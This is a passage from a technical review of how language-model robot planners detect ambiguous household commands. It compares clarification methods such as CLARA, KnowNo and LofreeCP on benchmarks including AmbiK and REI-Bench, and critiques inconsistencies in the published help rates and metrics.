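| Detection, CLARA | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.870 |
| Detection, best other method | 0.736 | 0.628 | 0.867 |
| Accuracy, CLARA | 0.447 | 0.556 | 0.710 |
| Accuracy, Inner Monologue prompts | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.513 |
| Accuracy, direct question to the model | 0.362 | 0.376 | 0.532 |

All three models are from 2023 or earlier. InstructGPT here is text-davinci-003, which is labeled GPT-3.5 in the KnowNo comparison. The GPT-3.5 in this table is the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. The Inner Monologue prompts contain worked examples of questions and refusals. The last row shows a modified version of a method called CLAM, which asks the model which class the command belongs to.

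On LLaMA, neither prompt-based baseline beat the score of about 0.37 that a program would get by answering "infeasible" every time. CLARA leads considerably in accuracy but only slightly in detection, where a method that uses the model's own word probabilities came within 0.003 of it on InstructGPT. Repeated planning is more useful for models whose word probabilities are unavailable, as GPT-3.5's were.

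CLARA guesses silently only when it labels an ambiguous command clear, and Park and colleagues don't publish how often that happened with InstructGPT. The 0.710 accuracy doesn't give the number, because the 29% of commands that were mislabelled also include clear ones that triggered a needless question, infeasible ones that CLARA took for ambiguous, and ambiguous ones that it refused. The accuracy hardly limits the number either, since 29% of the dataset is about 1,500 commands, nearly as many as all the ambiguous ones.

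Their tabletop simulation, in which an arm moves blocks and bowls, comes closer. It had 60 ambiguous setups, and the system could ask one question per command.

| Share of commands with a question | LLaMA 30B | GPT-3.5 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous commands | 35% | 50% | 72% |
| Clear commands | 39% | 32% | 27% |

CLARA therefore asked nothing on 65%, 50% and 28% of the ambiguous commands. It may have rejected some of these as infeasible, so the percentages are upper limits on how often it guessed silently. With LLaMA, it asked slightly more often about clear commands than about ambiguous ones, so its questions didn't help tell the two apart. With InstructGPT, success on the ambiguous commands rose from 17% to 56% after CLARA had the chance to ask. In a small trial with a robot arm that handed objects to people, the InstructGPT version asked about five of six ambiguous commands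 and one of six clear ones. Like KnowNo's help rate, these figures don't show how often the models would ask on their own.

### Three commands that went wrong

The appendix to the paper lists failures, and some show silent guessing in more detail than the averages do.

The cooking robot, told to "Cook something delicious for me", grabbed bacon, heated it, and went on to bread. The command was labeled "ambiguous", but CLARA classified it as clear. The two grabbing steps had uncertainty scores of 0.59 and 0.82, below the threshold of 1.24. (The accompanying text gives 1.22, which matches none of the steps shown.) Both heating steps scored 0, since every plan is to heat the bacon once the robot is holding it. Uncertainty therefore has to be checked at the step where the robot makes the choice, because the later steps will look certain.

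A second command, "Give someone something to drink", left both the drink and the person open. The score was high enough to trigger a question, and the robot asked who should get the drink but not whether to bring the Coke or the Fanta. Its plan already named the Coke. A system can therefore ask about one choice in a command and still make another silently. The printed plan also gives the can to a person in a blue shirt, although the scene lists only people in black and white shirts. That may be a typing error, but the model may also have copied the recipient from the first worked example in the published prompt for this task, which is about a person in a blue shirt.

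CLARA failed more safely on "Give a massage in the kitchen." The command doesn't say who wants the massage, but CLARA classified it as infeasible instead of asking.

### What the varied prompts add

Park and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using InstructGPT.

| Version | Detection on SaGC | Detection on the tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.870 | 0.864 |
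| Without the phrase about ambiguity | 0.861 | 0.801 |
| Without varied prompts | 0.852 | 0.762 |

On SaGC the losses are 0.009 and 0.018, small enough that I wouldn't build much on them without error bars.

The tabletop losses are larger, at 0.063 and 0.102. One reason may be that the tabletop test compares clear commands only with ambiguous ones, while more than half of SaGC's unclear commands are infeasible, and those may produce widely varying plans under any prompt.

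The tabletop result supports the suspicion behind the method. When the prompt stays fixed, whatever biases the model towards the red block does so each time, so the repeated plans agree more than the ambiguous command warrants.

### Examples, object order and the code underneath

CLARA treats the worked examples as a source of noise, but builders of household planners use them to guide the planner. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), the prompt includes the stored example most similar to the new task, so "Apply lotion" comes with a worked plan for "Shave". *LLM-Planner* (2022) reports a significant drop in planning accuracy when random examples replace retrieved ones. *HELP* (2025), a household planner for medium-sized open models, reports that retrieval improved every model compared with a fixed set of examples. These results concern whether a plan is correct, not which of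 two cups the planner picks when the command could mean either. But if the stored example most like "put the cup away" ends at the dishwasher, the planner is presumably more likely to choose the dishwasher. That is useful if the example came from the same household, but otherwise the preference is accidental.

The order of examples and options in the prompt also affects the planner's choice. Earlier work summarised in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) found that rearranging the same examples could change accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15% in either direction. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) conjectures that the order of options matters when the model is unsure between its top candidates and also favours certain positions. This fits the example of the two cups well, because a vague command leaves the top candidates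 nearly tied. Ren and colleagues shuffle KnowNo's options for this reason.

Newer models can still favor the first option. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a Qwen model on a related task, choosing among images. The model picked the first image in 44.8% of calls, where an even spread would give 27.8%, and reordering the images changed its choice on 54% of prompts. Replacing the letter labels with meaningless codes didn't reduce the bias, so the cause was position rather than the letter A. On prompts where the model chose the same image in every order, its advantage over random choice was more than twice as large as on the full set.

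Evidence from robot planning itself is more limited. In *LLM-guided Task and Motion Planning using Knowledge-based Reasoning* (2024), a baseline planner succeeded about 99.5% of the time on "Put bowl, banana, and apple in plate". When the objects were listed in reverse order and the wording was vaguer, its success rate fell to as low as 0%. Because both changed, the drop can't be attributed to order alone. In *PlanU* (2025), by contrast, shuffling the sentences of a salad-making task barely affected the planner's results. But making a salad to a set recipe doesn't involve choosing between equally good readings, so order was less likely to matter.

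Success rates can also hide how often the model, rather than chance, makes the choice. In *Can an Embodied Agent Find Your "Cat-shaped Mug"?*, Dorbala, Mullen and Manocha (2023) had GPT-3 name an object for a home robot to walk towards, and sent the robot in a random direction whenever the answer was unusable. Putting the object list first in the prompt raised the share of usable answers from 71% to 95%, so the share replaced by a random direction fell from 29% to 5%. The robot found its target 33.8% of the time with both prompts.

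Sometimes the software that carries out the plan chooses the object, rather than the language model. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested household planners in two simulators whose skills specify only a type of object, such as "pick up the plate". The plan is as vague as the command, and if there are several plates, the simulator takes the nearest one. CLARA's check would miss this ambiguity because all 15 plans would use the word "plate". *LLM-Planner* is a milder case. It raises the scores of objects present in the scene, so "Turn on the lamp" becomes a table lamp if that is what the room contains. This works well when the room has one type of lamp, but gives no reason to prefer either type when it has two.

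### When repeated answers mislead

CLARA infers that a command is unclear if the plans for it are unstable and clear if they are stable, but either inference can be wrong.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this with ordinary questions instead of robot commands. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacked a detail needed to answer it. They ran 16 uncertainty measures on five models that had not been trained for reasoning, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1.

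They rated each measure by how well it singled out bad answers, with 1 for the best possible ranking and 0 for a random one. The best measure that compared repeated answers scored 0.580 on questions with one right answer. Its score fell to 0.420 on questions with several right answers, and to 0.427 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

The two drops have opposite causes. If *N* answers are equally good, a well-behaved model gives each a probability of about 1/*N*, so its repeated answers differ. A robot planner would therefore look uncertain about "bring me a soda" even when the user would be happy with either can. On ambiguous questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and repeated it, so their answers looked more certain than their wrong answers to clear questions. Similarly, a planner that always takes "the cup" to mean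 the blue one would get a σ of 0. PaLM-2L's preference for the top drawer could be another example, if it persists when the examples in the prompt change.

Instability can also come from the scene. In a household simulator, Park and colleagues gave CLARA the command "put a saltshaker in drawer 1". The first step scored 1.21, below the threshold of 1.5, and the robot asked nothing. When the command was "put something in the drawer 1", the first step scored 1.55 and the robot asked what to put there. After the user answered "saltshaker", the score rose to 2.14 because the robot hadn't found the saltshaker yet. The robot interrupted the user to ask where the saltshaker was, even though the command was now clear.

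Later methods try to separate these causes. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates how clear a command is, how familiar the task is, and how likely the plan is to succeed. To estimate clarity, one version of the system asks a language model whether the command is enough to identify the object and the place. The system then combines the three estimates into a single number, which helps decide whether to stop but doesn't show why. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a model read its own conflicting answers and diagnose why they conflict, so the method can't be used when the answers agree. When the diagnosis was ambiguity, clarifying the question greatly reduced the uncertainty, which suggests that the diagnosis was often right.

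*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method that generates several clarified versions of an input and compares the model's predictions across them. If the clarifications include both "put the blue cup away" and "put the white cup away", the plans differ even if the planner would always have chosen the blue cup when given the original command. But "bring me a Coke" and "bring me a Pepsi" also lead to different plans, and the comparison can't show whether the user minds which one arrives.

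## How often planners ask when vague and clear commands are paired

The help rate is the share of commands on which a system asks a person for help. It counts both needless and useful questions, as KnowNo's 67% in the kitchen did. It can't show whether vagueness caused the questions unless the test also includes clear commands. The cleanest test pairs each vague command with a clear version of it in the same scene.

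### Two planners with the same help rate

Suppose two planners each receive 100 vague and 100 clear commands. The numbers are invented.

| Planner | Questions about vague commands | Questions about clear commands | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 50% |

Planner A asks questions as if at random, while Planner B's questions depend mostly on the command's wording. A acts on 50 vague commands without asking, and B on only 10. Testing on vague commands alone would distinguish these two planners, but a planner that asked about every command would score 100% and look better than both.

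*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns penalties to such errors for a system that decides whether a robot should execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous command, 1 for asking about a clear one and 0 for the right response. With these values, planner A's penalties add up to 300 and planner B's to 60. Derner presents the values as an operator's preference, so another household could set them differently.

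Researchers outside robotics have also started to test agents on both vague and clear commands. *CLEAT* (2026) compares ways of making software agents clarify written instructions and finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in how well they identify when a question is needed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs scenarios that lack a detail with variants in which the agent should act.

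### A thousand pairs of kitchen commands

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest paired test for household robots. It contains 1,000 pairs of written kitchen commands, twice as many as the workshop version (Panov, Kovalev and Ivanova, 2024).

In one pair, the scene includes a ceramic mug and a glass mug. The clear command is to make coffee with the machine and pour it into a ceramic mug, while the vague one has only "a mug". In another pair, the scene includes a plastic food storage container, a glass one, honey, two cereals and five pies. The clear command is "Fill the glass food storage container with honey for convenient storage." The vague one omits "glass" and "for convenient storage". Each pair comes with a clarification question and its answer, which for the honey command are "Which type of food storage container should I use to fill with honey?" and "The glass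 food storage container."

Ivanova and colleagues listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items and drew from them at random to make 1,000 scenes, averaging about 23 objects each. Mistral, a language model, wrote the clear commands, and ChatGPT wrote three vague versions of each. People then chose the most natural version and corrected it where necessary. Three team members did the labelling and agreed more than 95% of the time.

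The pairs fall into three types, according to what someone would need to know to resolve the vagueness:

- **Preferences (42%)** depend on what this user wants, as with the mugs. The robot should always ask.
- **Common sense (42.5%)** covers things most people know. If the scene has chicken eggs and goose eggs and the command is to crack "two eggs" into the blender, the robot should normally take the chicken eggs without asking.
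- **Safety (15.5%)** covers choices such as which plate can go in the microwave. Here too, the robot should usually know the answer, though Ivanova and colleagues are more forgiving of an obvious question when a mistake could be dangerous.

To tell preference commands from the other two types, labellers imagined a stranger giving them the command. If they wouldn't ask the stranger about a missing detail, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, they labelled the command as common sense or safety. Only the preference commands are therefore underspecified in a way that matters to the user. The other two types test whether a planner knows what a sensible listener would take for granted, so a planner does well not to ask about those details.

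Even some of the preference commands may not need a question. "Pour it into a mug" could easily mean that any mug will do, whereas "the food storage container" suggests that the speaker means a particular one. Ivanova and colleagues say they left out commands with several acceptable outcomes, such as "Bring me something sweet", but "a mug" is close to one. They also treat each command as the start of a conversation. If the user has just asked for the ceramic cup and then says "Put the cup on the kitchen table", a person would know which cup to move, but AmbiK still classes the command as ambiguous.

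### What the models had to do

Each prompt in these tests gave the model the scene, the command, any earlier steps, and the next step from a ready-made plan. The model only had to turn that next step into a concrete action, not plan the complete job. For the vague honey command, the step is "Locate the food storage container", and for the clear one it is "Locate the glass food storage container."

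Ivanova and colleagues compared five methods for deciding whether to ask:

- KnowNo, here without its fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the right action isn't among the four that the model lists, no letter stands for it.
- LAP, which Mullen and Manocha published in 2024, works in a similar way but also adjusts each score for whether the objects are present and whether the model considers the action possible and safe.
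- LofreeCP, by Su and colleagues (2024), doesn't need the model's internal probabilities. It asks the model repeatedly and uses how often each answer appears, how similar the answers are and how widely they spread.
- Binary and No Help, two baselines from the KnowNo study. In both, the model names a single action, which it labels "Certain" or "Uncertain" only in Binary.

The first three used 100 commands for calibration, half of them clear, and aimed for 80% success. KnowNo's original experiments used 400 calibration commands. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 (both accessed in August 2024), the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and Llama-3-8B. In some runs, Llama-2 wrote the options and a small model, Flan-T5, chose among them. All of these models are now old, so their rates don't predict how often a current planner asks.

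### Five metrics and one jar of honey

Intent coverage rate checks for keywords from the action that the user wanted. For the honey command the keyword is "glass". If TUI is the number of keywords and FUI the number found in the prediction set, then

$$\mathrm{ICR} = \frac{\mathrm{FUI}}{\mathrm{TUI}}$$

The help rate is the average of a yes-or-no value for each command. With SS for the number of options in the set,

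$$\mathrm{HR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } SS > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correct help rate (CHR) gives a preference command 1 if HR is 1, and gives any other command 1 if HR is 0. Set size correctness compares the prediction set PS with a list CS of the objects that a person might hesitate between:

$$\mathrm{SSC} = \frac{|CS \cap PS|}{|CS \cup PS|}$$

This ratio is the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Ivanova and colleagues use it only for preference commands about objects.

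For the vague honey command, the formulas give these values:

| Options left in the set | Intent coverage | Help | Correct help | Set size correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plastic and glass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| glass only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| plastic only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set containing only the glass container is a lucky guess, while one containing only the plastic container is an unlucky guess. An empty set leaves the robot with nothing to do, so it isn't a guess, but the help rate treats all three sets the same. For a clear command, an empty set even results in a correct help rate of 1.

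A robot that never asked a question would score 1 on all 1,000 clear commands and on the 580 common-sense and safety commands, giving it a correct help rate of 79% across all 2,000 commands. Ivanova and colleagues report the types separately, so this flattering average doesn't appear in their results.

The fifth metric, ambiguity differentiation, uses the pairs directly. A pair scores 1 if the set for the vague command is larger than the set for the clear one:

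$$\mathrm{AmbDif} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } PSS_{\text{amb}} > PSS_{\text{unamb}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PSS is the size of the prediction set. The clear command's set must also not be empty. For Binary, a pair scores 1 if the model labels the vague command "Uncertain" and the clear one "Certain".

### Help rates on vague and clear commands

Each cell gives the help rate on preference commands first and the rate on clear commands second.

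| Model | KnowNo | LAP | LofreeCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.75 |

Binary and No Help have a help rate of 0.00 for every model and every type of command, and so do KnowNo and LAP when Flan-T5 chooses the option.

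In these figures, the planners resemble planner A. Only Llama-3-8B with LofreeCP asked more often about preference commands than about clear ones, and its lead of 0.02 is too small to mean anything. GPT-3.5 with LofreeCP asked noticeably more often about the clear commands. It also asked a question for 40% of the common-sense commands, when it should not have asked, but for only 24% of the preference commands.

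Under Derner's penalties, a robot that asked about every command would score 1 per pair, for the needless question about the clear version. Every combination in the table scores a higher penalty. The lowest is 1.05, for Llama-2-7B with LofreeCP, which asked about practically everything. GPT-4 with LofreeCP would score 4.32.

People in a real kitchen wouldn't give vague and clear commands in equal numbers, however. With the same penalties, never asking has a lower total penalty than always asking once fewer than one command in six is vague. Ivanova and colleagues cite work by Madureira and Schlangen in which clarification made up about 11% of interactions where one person instructs another, compared with about 4% of spontaneous conversation. People would probably tire of a robot that asked about every command.

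### Scores for telling the pair apart

The ambiguity differentiation scores look more encouraging at first.

| Model | KnowNo | LAP | LofreeCP | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B with Flan-T5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not tested | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

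Ivanova and colleagues report 15 scores on this metric for KnowNo, LAP and Binary. Nine are above 10%, and the highest is 40%, which contradicts their statement that no method except LofreeCP reaches 10%. They kept both the statement and the scores in the version they published in July 2025 at the ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

Even a score of 40% isn't enough to show that a planner can tell vague commands from clear ones. Suppose a planner gives each command a set of one, two, three or four options, with equal probability and regardless of the wording. A pair of commands then has 16 equally likely combinations of set sizes, and the vague command gets the larger set in six of them, so this planner would score 37.5% on average.

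Ivanova and colleagues don't report how often the clear command got the larger set. If that happened on 10% of pairs, a score of 40% would be evidence of some ability to tell the commands apart, but if it also happened on 40%, the score would be noise. The nearly equal help rates make noise the likelier explanation for Llama-3-8B with KnowNo.

With Binary, a model that randomly says "Uncertain" half the time would get a quarter of the pairs right, so Llama-2-7B's 17% isn't evidence that it can tell vague commands from clear ones either.

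### With and without the earlier steps

KnowNo's original kitchen commands need only one action, while the average AmbiK plan has more than seven. Ivanova and colleagues therefore tested whether the earlier steps in the prompt affected intent coverage, using only GPT-3.5. They did not compare help rates.

| Method | Clear: with earlier steps / single action only | Preferences: with earlier steps / single action only |
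|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.36 / 0.29 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| LAP | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| LofreeCP | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Binary | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.62 |

They conclude that the earlier steps make no significant difference overall and help KnowNo and LAP slightly. For Binary on preference commands, though, coverage rose from 0.37 to 0.62 without those steps, by far the largest change in the comparison. LofreeCP's coverage didn't change, to two decimal places, for any of the four types of command. If its prompt really changed, that is surprising, because the method relies on repeated sampling.

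The figures with earlier steps don't match the main results for GPT-3.5, though they should. On clear commands, KnowNo's figure is 0.28 in the main results and 0.36 with earlier steps, Binary's is 0.69 and 0.91, and LAP's is 0.02 and 0.41. Ivanova and colleagues don't explain the differences. Because two reports of apparently the same condition differ this much, a change of a few hundredths between prompts is weak evidence of a real difference.

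### The same methods on KnowNo's commands

GPT-3.5 behaved very differently when Ivanova and colleagues gave it the 300 kitchen commands from the KnowNo study.

| Method | Help rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LAP | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| LofreeCP | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Binary | 0.99 | not reported |
| No Help | 0.00 | not reported |

The rerun came close to the original help rate of 86% for text-davinci-003 but fell short of the original success rate of 87%. (In their main text, Ivanova and colleagues give the new help rate as 0.8.)

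The high help rate isn't evidence of good judgment, because KnowNo and Binary also flagged most of the unambiguous commands. By the paper's count, 170 of the 300 commands are ambiguous and 130 are not. KnowNo asked about 255 commands, including at least 85 of the 130 unambiguous ones. Binary labelled about 297 commands "Uncertain", including at least about 127 of those 130.

With the same method and model, the help rate was 0.85 on KnowNo's kitchen commands and 0.00 on AmbiK's. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the low help rates on AmbiK to overconfidence, since GPT models in particular score their top option much higher than the rest. But an overconfident GPT-3.5 should have asked few questions about KnowNo's commands too. AmbiK's longer prompts and larger scenes may have made it more confident, but the calibration values suggest a simpler explanation.

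### Why some systems couldn't ask

In KnowNo, the letter scores add up to 1. Two options can both pass the cut-off only if it is 0.5 or lower, and a system with a higher cut-off can't ask a question about any command. Ivanova and colleagues list a "CP value" from the calibration for each model:

| Model | CP value for KnowNo | Help rate, preferences | Help rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
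| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B with Flan-T5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

If these values are the cut-offs, they fully explain the pattern. The three systems with values above 0.5 never asked, and the two with lower values asked about half the time. With a cut-off of 1.00, GPT-4's set can contain one option if the model is almost certain of it, and is otherwise empty.

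But the CP values could instead be the calibration quantiles, which both KnowNo and *CoFineLLM* subtract from 1 to get the cut-off. In that case, the right cut-off for the GPT models would be about 0.00, so KnowNo would keep nearly every option and ask nearly every time. The cut-offs for the two Llama models would be 0.74 and 0.83, so those systems could never ask. The published help rates show the opposite, so the experiment must have compared the scores with the CP values directly, which would be an error if the values are quantiles.

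The coverage figures suggest that something went wrong. A correct cut-off of 1.00 would mean that GPT-4 gave the right option a score of almost exactly 1 in at least 80% of the calibration cases, so it should have done about as well on new commands of the same kind. Instead, its sets contained 9% of the keywords for clear commands and 2% for preference commands. The gap on clear commands is too wide to be explained by the slight difference between finding keywords and including the right option, or by the calibration accepting either container for a vague command.

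Such low coverage also suggests that many sets were empty. With Binary, which always produces an action, GPT-4 covered 69% of the keywords for clear commands. If KnowNo's non-empty sets were about as good, only around one set in eight contained anything. The scores for set size correctness also suggest that many sets were empty. A set with one of two acceptable containers would score 0.5, but Ivanova and colleagues report that scores were usually 0 and no method reached 20%. Sets full of irrelevant objects could also produce those scores, but they probably wouldn't produce help rates of zero.

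An empty set means the method failed to choose an action. This may have happened in most of GPT-4's cases, so its help rate of 0.00 doesn't mean that it silently picked a mug every time.

### Scores that contradict the zeros

For KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, a pair counts towards ambiguity differentiation only if the clear command's set has at least one option and the vague command's set is larger. The vague command's set must then have at least two options, in which case the planner asks a question, so the differentiation score cannot exceed the help rate on the vague commands.

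GPT-3.5 with KnowNo has a differentiation score of 0.27 and a help rate of 0.00 on all three types of vague command. GPT-4 has a score of 0.16 and the same help rates. Llama-3-8B with LAP has a score of 0.40 and help rates of 0.08 or 0.09. These figures can't all follow from the published formulas.

One possible cause is that the condition about empty sets wasn't applied. A pair would then count when the clear command produced an empty set and the vague one produced a single option. With a cut-off of 1.00, this happens when the model is more certain about the vague command than about the clear one, and GPT-3.5's 0.27 would come from such pairs.

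Binary's zeros seem instead to come from the help-rate formula, which counts only sets with more than one option. Binary always names a single action, so its help rate is 0 however often the model outputs "Uncertain". Models did use that label. Llama-2-7B labeled the vague command uncertain and the clear one certain in 17% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 used "Uncertain" for 99% of KnowNo's commands. In that rerun, the label evidently counted as asking.

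No Help has an intent coverage of 0.00 for every model, even on clear commands, probably because of how the experiment scored it. It uses the same prompt as Binary to generate its single action, and Binary covered between 58% and 87% of the keywords on clear commands, so the two should perform about equally well. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that relying on a model's top prediction performs worst, but the zeros probably don't tell us what happens when a planner never asks.

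### The evidence that remains

Binary gives the most usable evidence on whether the models detected vagueness, because it needs no cut-off. The models could output "Uncertain", and one of the three worked examples in the prompt used that answer for a vague step about cheese. GPT-4 still separated only 3% of the pairs. More than half the pairs are about common sense or safety, where certainty is the right answer. But even if every pair the models separated was a preference pair, GPT-4 separated only about 7% of the preference pairs and GPT-3.5 about 10%.

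The published scores show that models are poor at telling vague commands from clear ones, but not that they fail to ask when a command is vague. A model can fail on a pair by calling both commands certain or both uncertain, and the scores don't separate the two. GPT-3.5's 99% on KnowNo's commands makes it a serious possibility that models are calling both uncertain.

Binary's coverage scores also give a rough idea of how much the missing word lowers coverage. GPT-4's single action covered 69% of the keywords on clear commands and 33% on preference commands, and Llama-2-7B fell from 87% to 22%. Llama-3-8B is an exception, with 58% and 62%. The clear figures average over the partners of all three types, so they don't exactly match the preference commands, but we would expect a drop when a model has to guess which container the user wants.

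None of the five metrics measures whether the planner stated its assumption. On the honey command, a robot that announced "I'll use the plastic container" and one that said nothing would get the same scores. In the prompt for Binary and No Help, the model continues a sentence that begins "I will", and the worked example for the cheese step reads "I will pick up cheddar cheese slices from the fridge." If a robot said this aloud before opening the fridge, it would be stating its assumption.

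## What happens when the guess is carried out in a home scene

In AmbiK's tests the models only produced text, so choosing the wrong container had no physical consequences. When a robot acts on a command, even in a simulator, a wrong reading can lead it to pick up the wrong object. But the success rate doesn't show which successes came from correct guesses, and robots also fail for many reasons unrelated to the command's wording.

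The right response also depends on where the robot could have found the missing detail. Sometimes the user mentioned it a minute earlier, and sometimes the robot can find it by looking around the room. The robot should ask mainly when only the user knows the detail.

### From "potato" to "the heated one"

In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) tested what happens when people stop naming objects. They took tasks from ALFRED, a collection of simulated household jobs such as heating, cooling or cleaning an object and then putting it somewhere. To exclude tasks that were too hard even with clear wording, they used only those that one planner, Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan, had completed from the original command. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote each command in a more conversational style and added some earlier remarks by the user.

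In one example, the user plans to make a baked potato and asks about butter and herbs. The clear version ends "put a heated potato in the sink", and the vague one ends "put a heated one in the sink". There are three levels of difficulty:

- **Explicit:** the objects keep their names in both the dialogue and the command.
- **Mixed:** the command uses vague references such as "it" or "the heated one", while the dialogue still names the objects.
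- **Implicit:** vague references also replace the names in the dialogue, except for the first one.

Each level has three kinds of dialogue. The standard kind contains everything relevant to the task. The noised kind adds a person or brand whose name resembles an object, such as a "Mrs. Rose" in a home with a rose. The short kind also has this noise but omits some phrases that name objects, possibly including the one the robot needs. The nine combinations cover 2,700 examples, and Jiang and colleagues tested planners on a sample of 1,000 tasks.

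They used six language models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. These are small models from 2024, which the team chose because many robots have to run their planner on board. The models worked inside four planning frameworks, in 12 combinations:

- SayCan, with the language model also judging whether a step is feasible
- DAG-Plan, in which the model draws up a graph of subtasks showing which must come first
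- HPE, which keeps a structured memory of earlier information
- LLM+P, in which the model translates the command into a formal planning problem for a conventional planning program to solve

LLM+P usually did worse than SayCan. A conventional planning program can find a flawless route to a goal, but if the language model writes "plate" instead of "potato" in the goal, the resulting plan will be for the wrong object.

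Success fell with vaguer references in every combination. Jiang and colleagues put the drops at between 7.4% and 36.9%, apparently counted in percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan, the success rates were:

| Dialogue | Explicit | Mixed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.9% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| Noised | 45.2% | 29.7% | 21.2% |
| Short | 50.3% | 28.8% | 20.8% |

The confusing names barely hurt performance. When the objects kept their names, the planner even did slightly better with the short dialogue, perhaps because it had less irrelevant text to process.

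The 46.9% is low for tasks that this same planner had already completed. Without any dialogue, it completed only 57.7% of the rewritten clear commands, so GPT-4o-mini's rewording and chance differences between runs together account for a drop of about 42 points. Adding the standard dialogue lowered the rate by another 11 points, to 46.9%. Vague references such as "it" or "the heated one" at the implicit level lowered it by another 25, and only this last drop measures the effect of vagueness.

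### Wrong objects and unfinished plans

Jiang and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. In an "object omission", the planner doesn't identify the target object, as when it takes "the heated one" to be a plate. In an "execution error", it identifies the right object but doesn't produce a complete sequence of actions. These are the rates with the standard dialogue, as a share of all tasks. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of plans that failed even though the planner had the right object.

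| Model and level | Object errors | Execution errors | Failed despite the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, explicit | 7.1% | 47.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mixed | 37.0% | 37.1% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, implicit | 46.2% | 29.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explicit | 22.6% | 30.5% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed | 38.8% | 31.1% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, implicit | 53.9% | 24.0% | 52% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, explicit | 28.6% | 44.4% | 62% |
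| DeepSeekMath 7B, mixed | 40.8% | 39.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, implicit | 57.8% | 27.5% | 65% |

Object errors rose sharply as commands became vaguer, most of all for GPT-4o-mini. The count of execution errors fell because a plan with the wrong object can't also count as an execution error, which left fewer plans in which one could occur. Among plans with the right object, the failure rate was somewhat higher at both vague levels than at the explicit one.

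"Object omission" is also broader than silent guessing. It covers a robot that confidently fetches a plate, but it could also cover one that wanders and never picks up anything relevant. One published failure falls between the two. The user asks the robot to chill "the outer layer of the sandwich" and put it on a white table. Using Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan, the robot correctly picks up the bread but then puts it down again. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to confusion with the lettuce.

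### When the conversation already contains the answer

A person who had heard the potato conversation wouldn't ask what "the heated one" meant. Under the definition of an underspecified command, a command like this has only one reading if the planner receives the dialogue. So most of REI-Bench tests whether planners can find a reading the user has already supplied. The short dialogue is an exception when it lacks the phrase that identified the target.

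Jiang and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 8B with SayCan on the commands alone, without the dialogue that could clarify which object "Put a heated one in the sink" refers to. Object errors rose to 81.6% at the mixed level and 85.1% at the implicit level, and the planner completed only 13.1% and 9.4% of the tasks. These figures reflect the harm from silent guessing better than the main results do, but they still don't separate wrong guesses from plans that made no progress.

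In the REI-Bench experiment, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, the planner has no action for asking the user, and there is no simulated user to reply. They aimed to improve the planner's own understanding, whereas earlier work studied robots that ask. So when a model chooses the wrong object in REI-Bench, that isn't evidence that it would have stayed silent if it could have asked.

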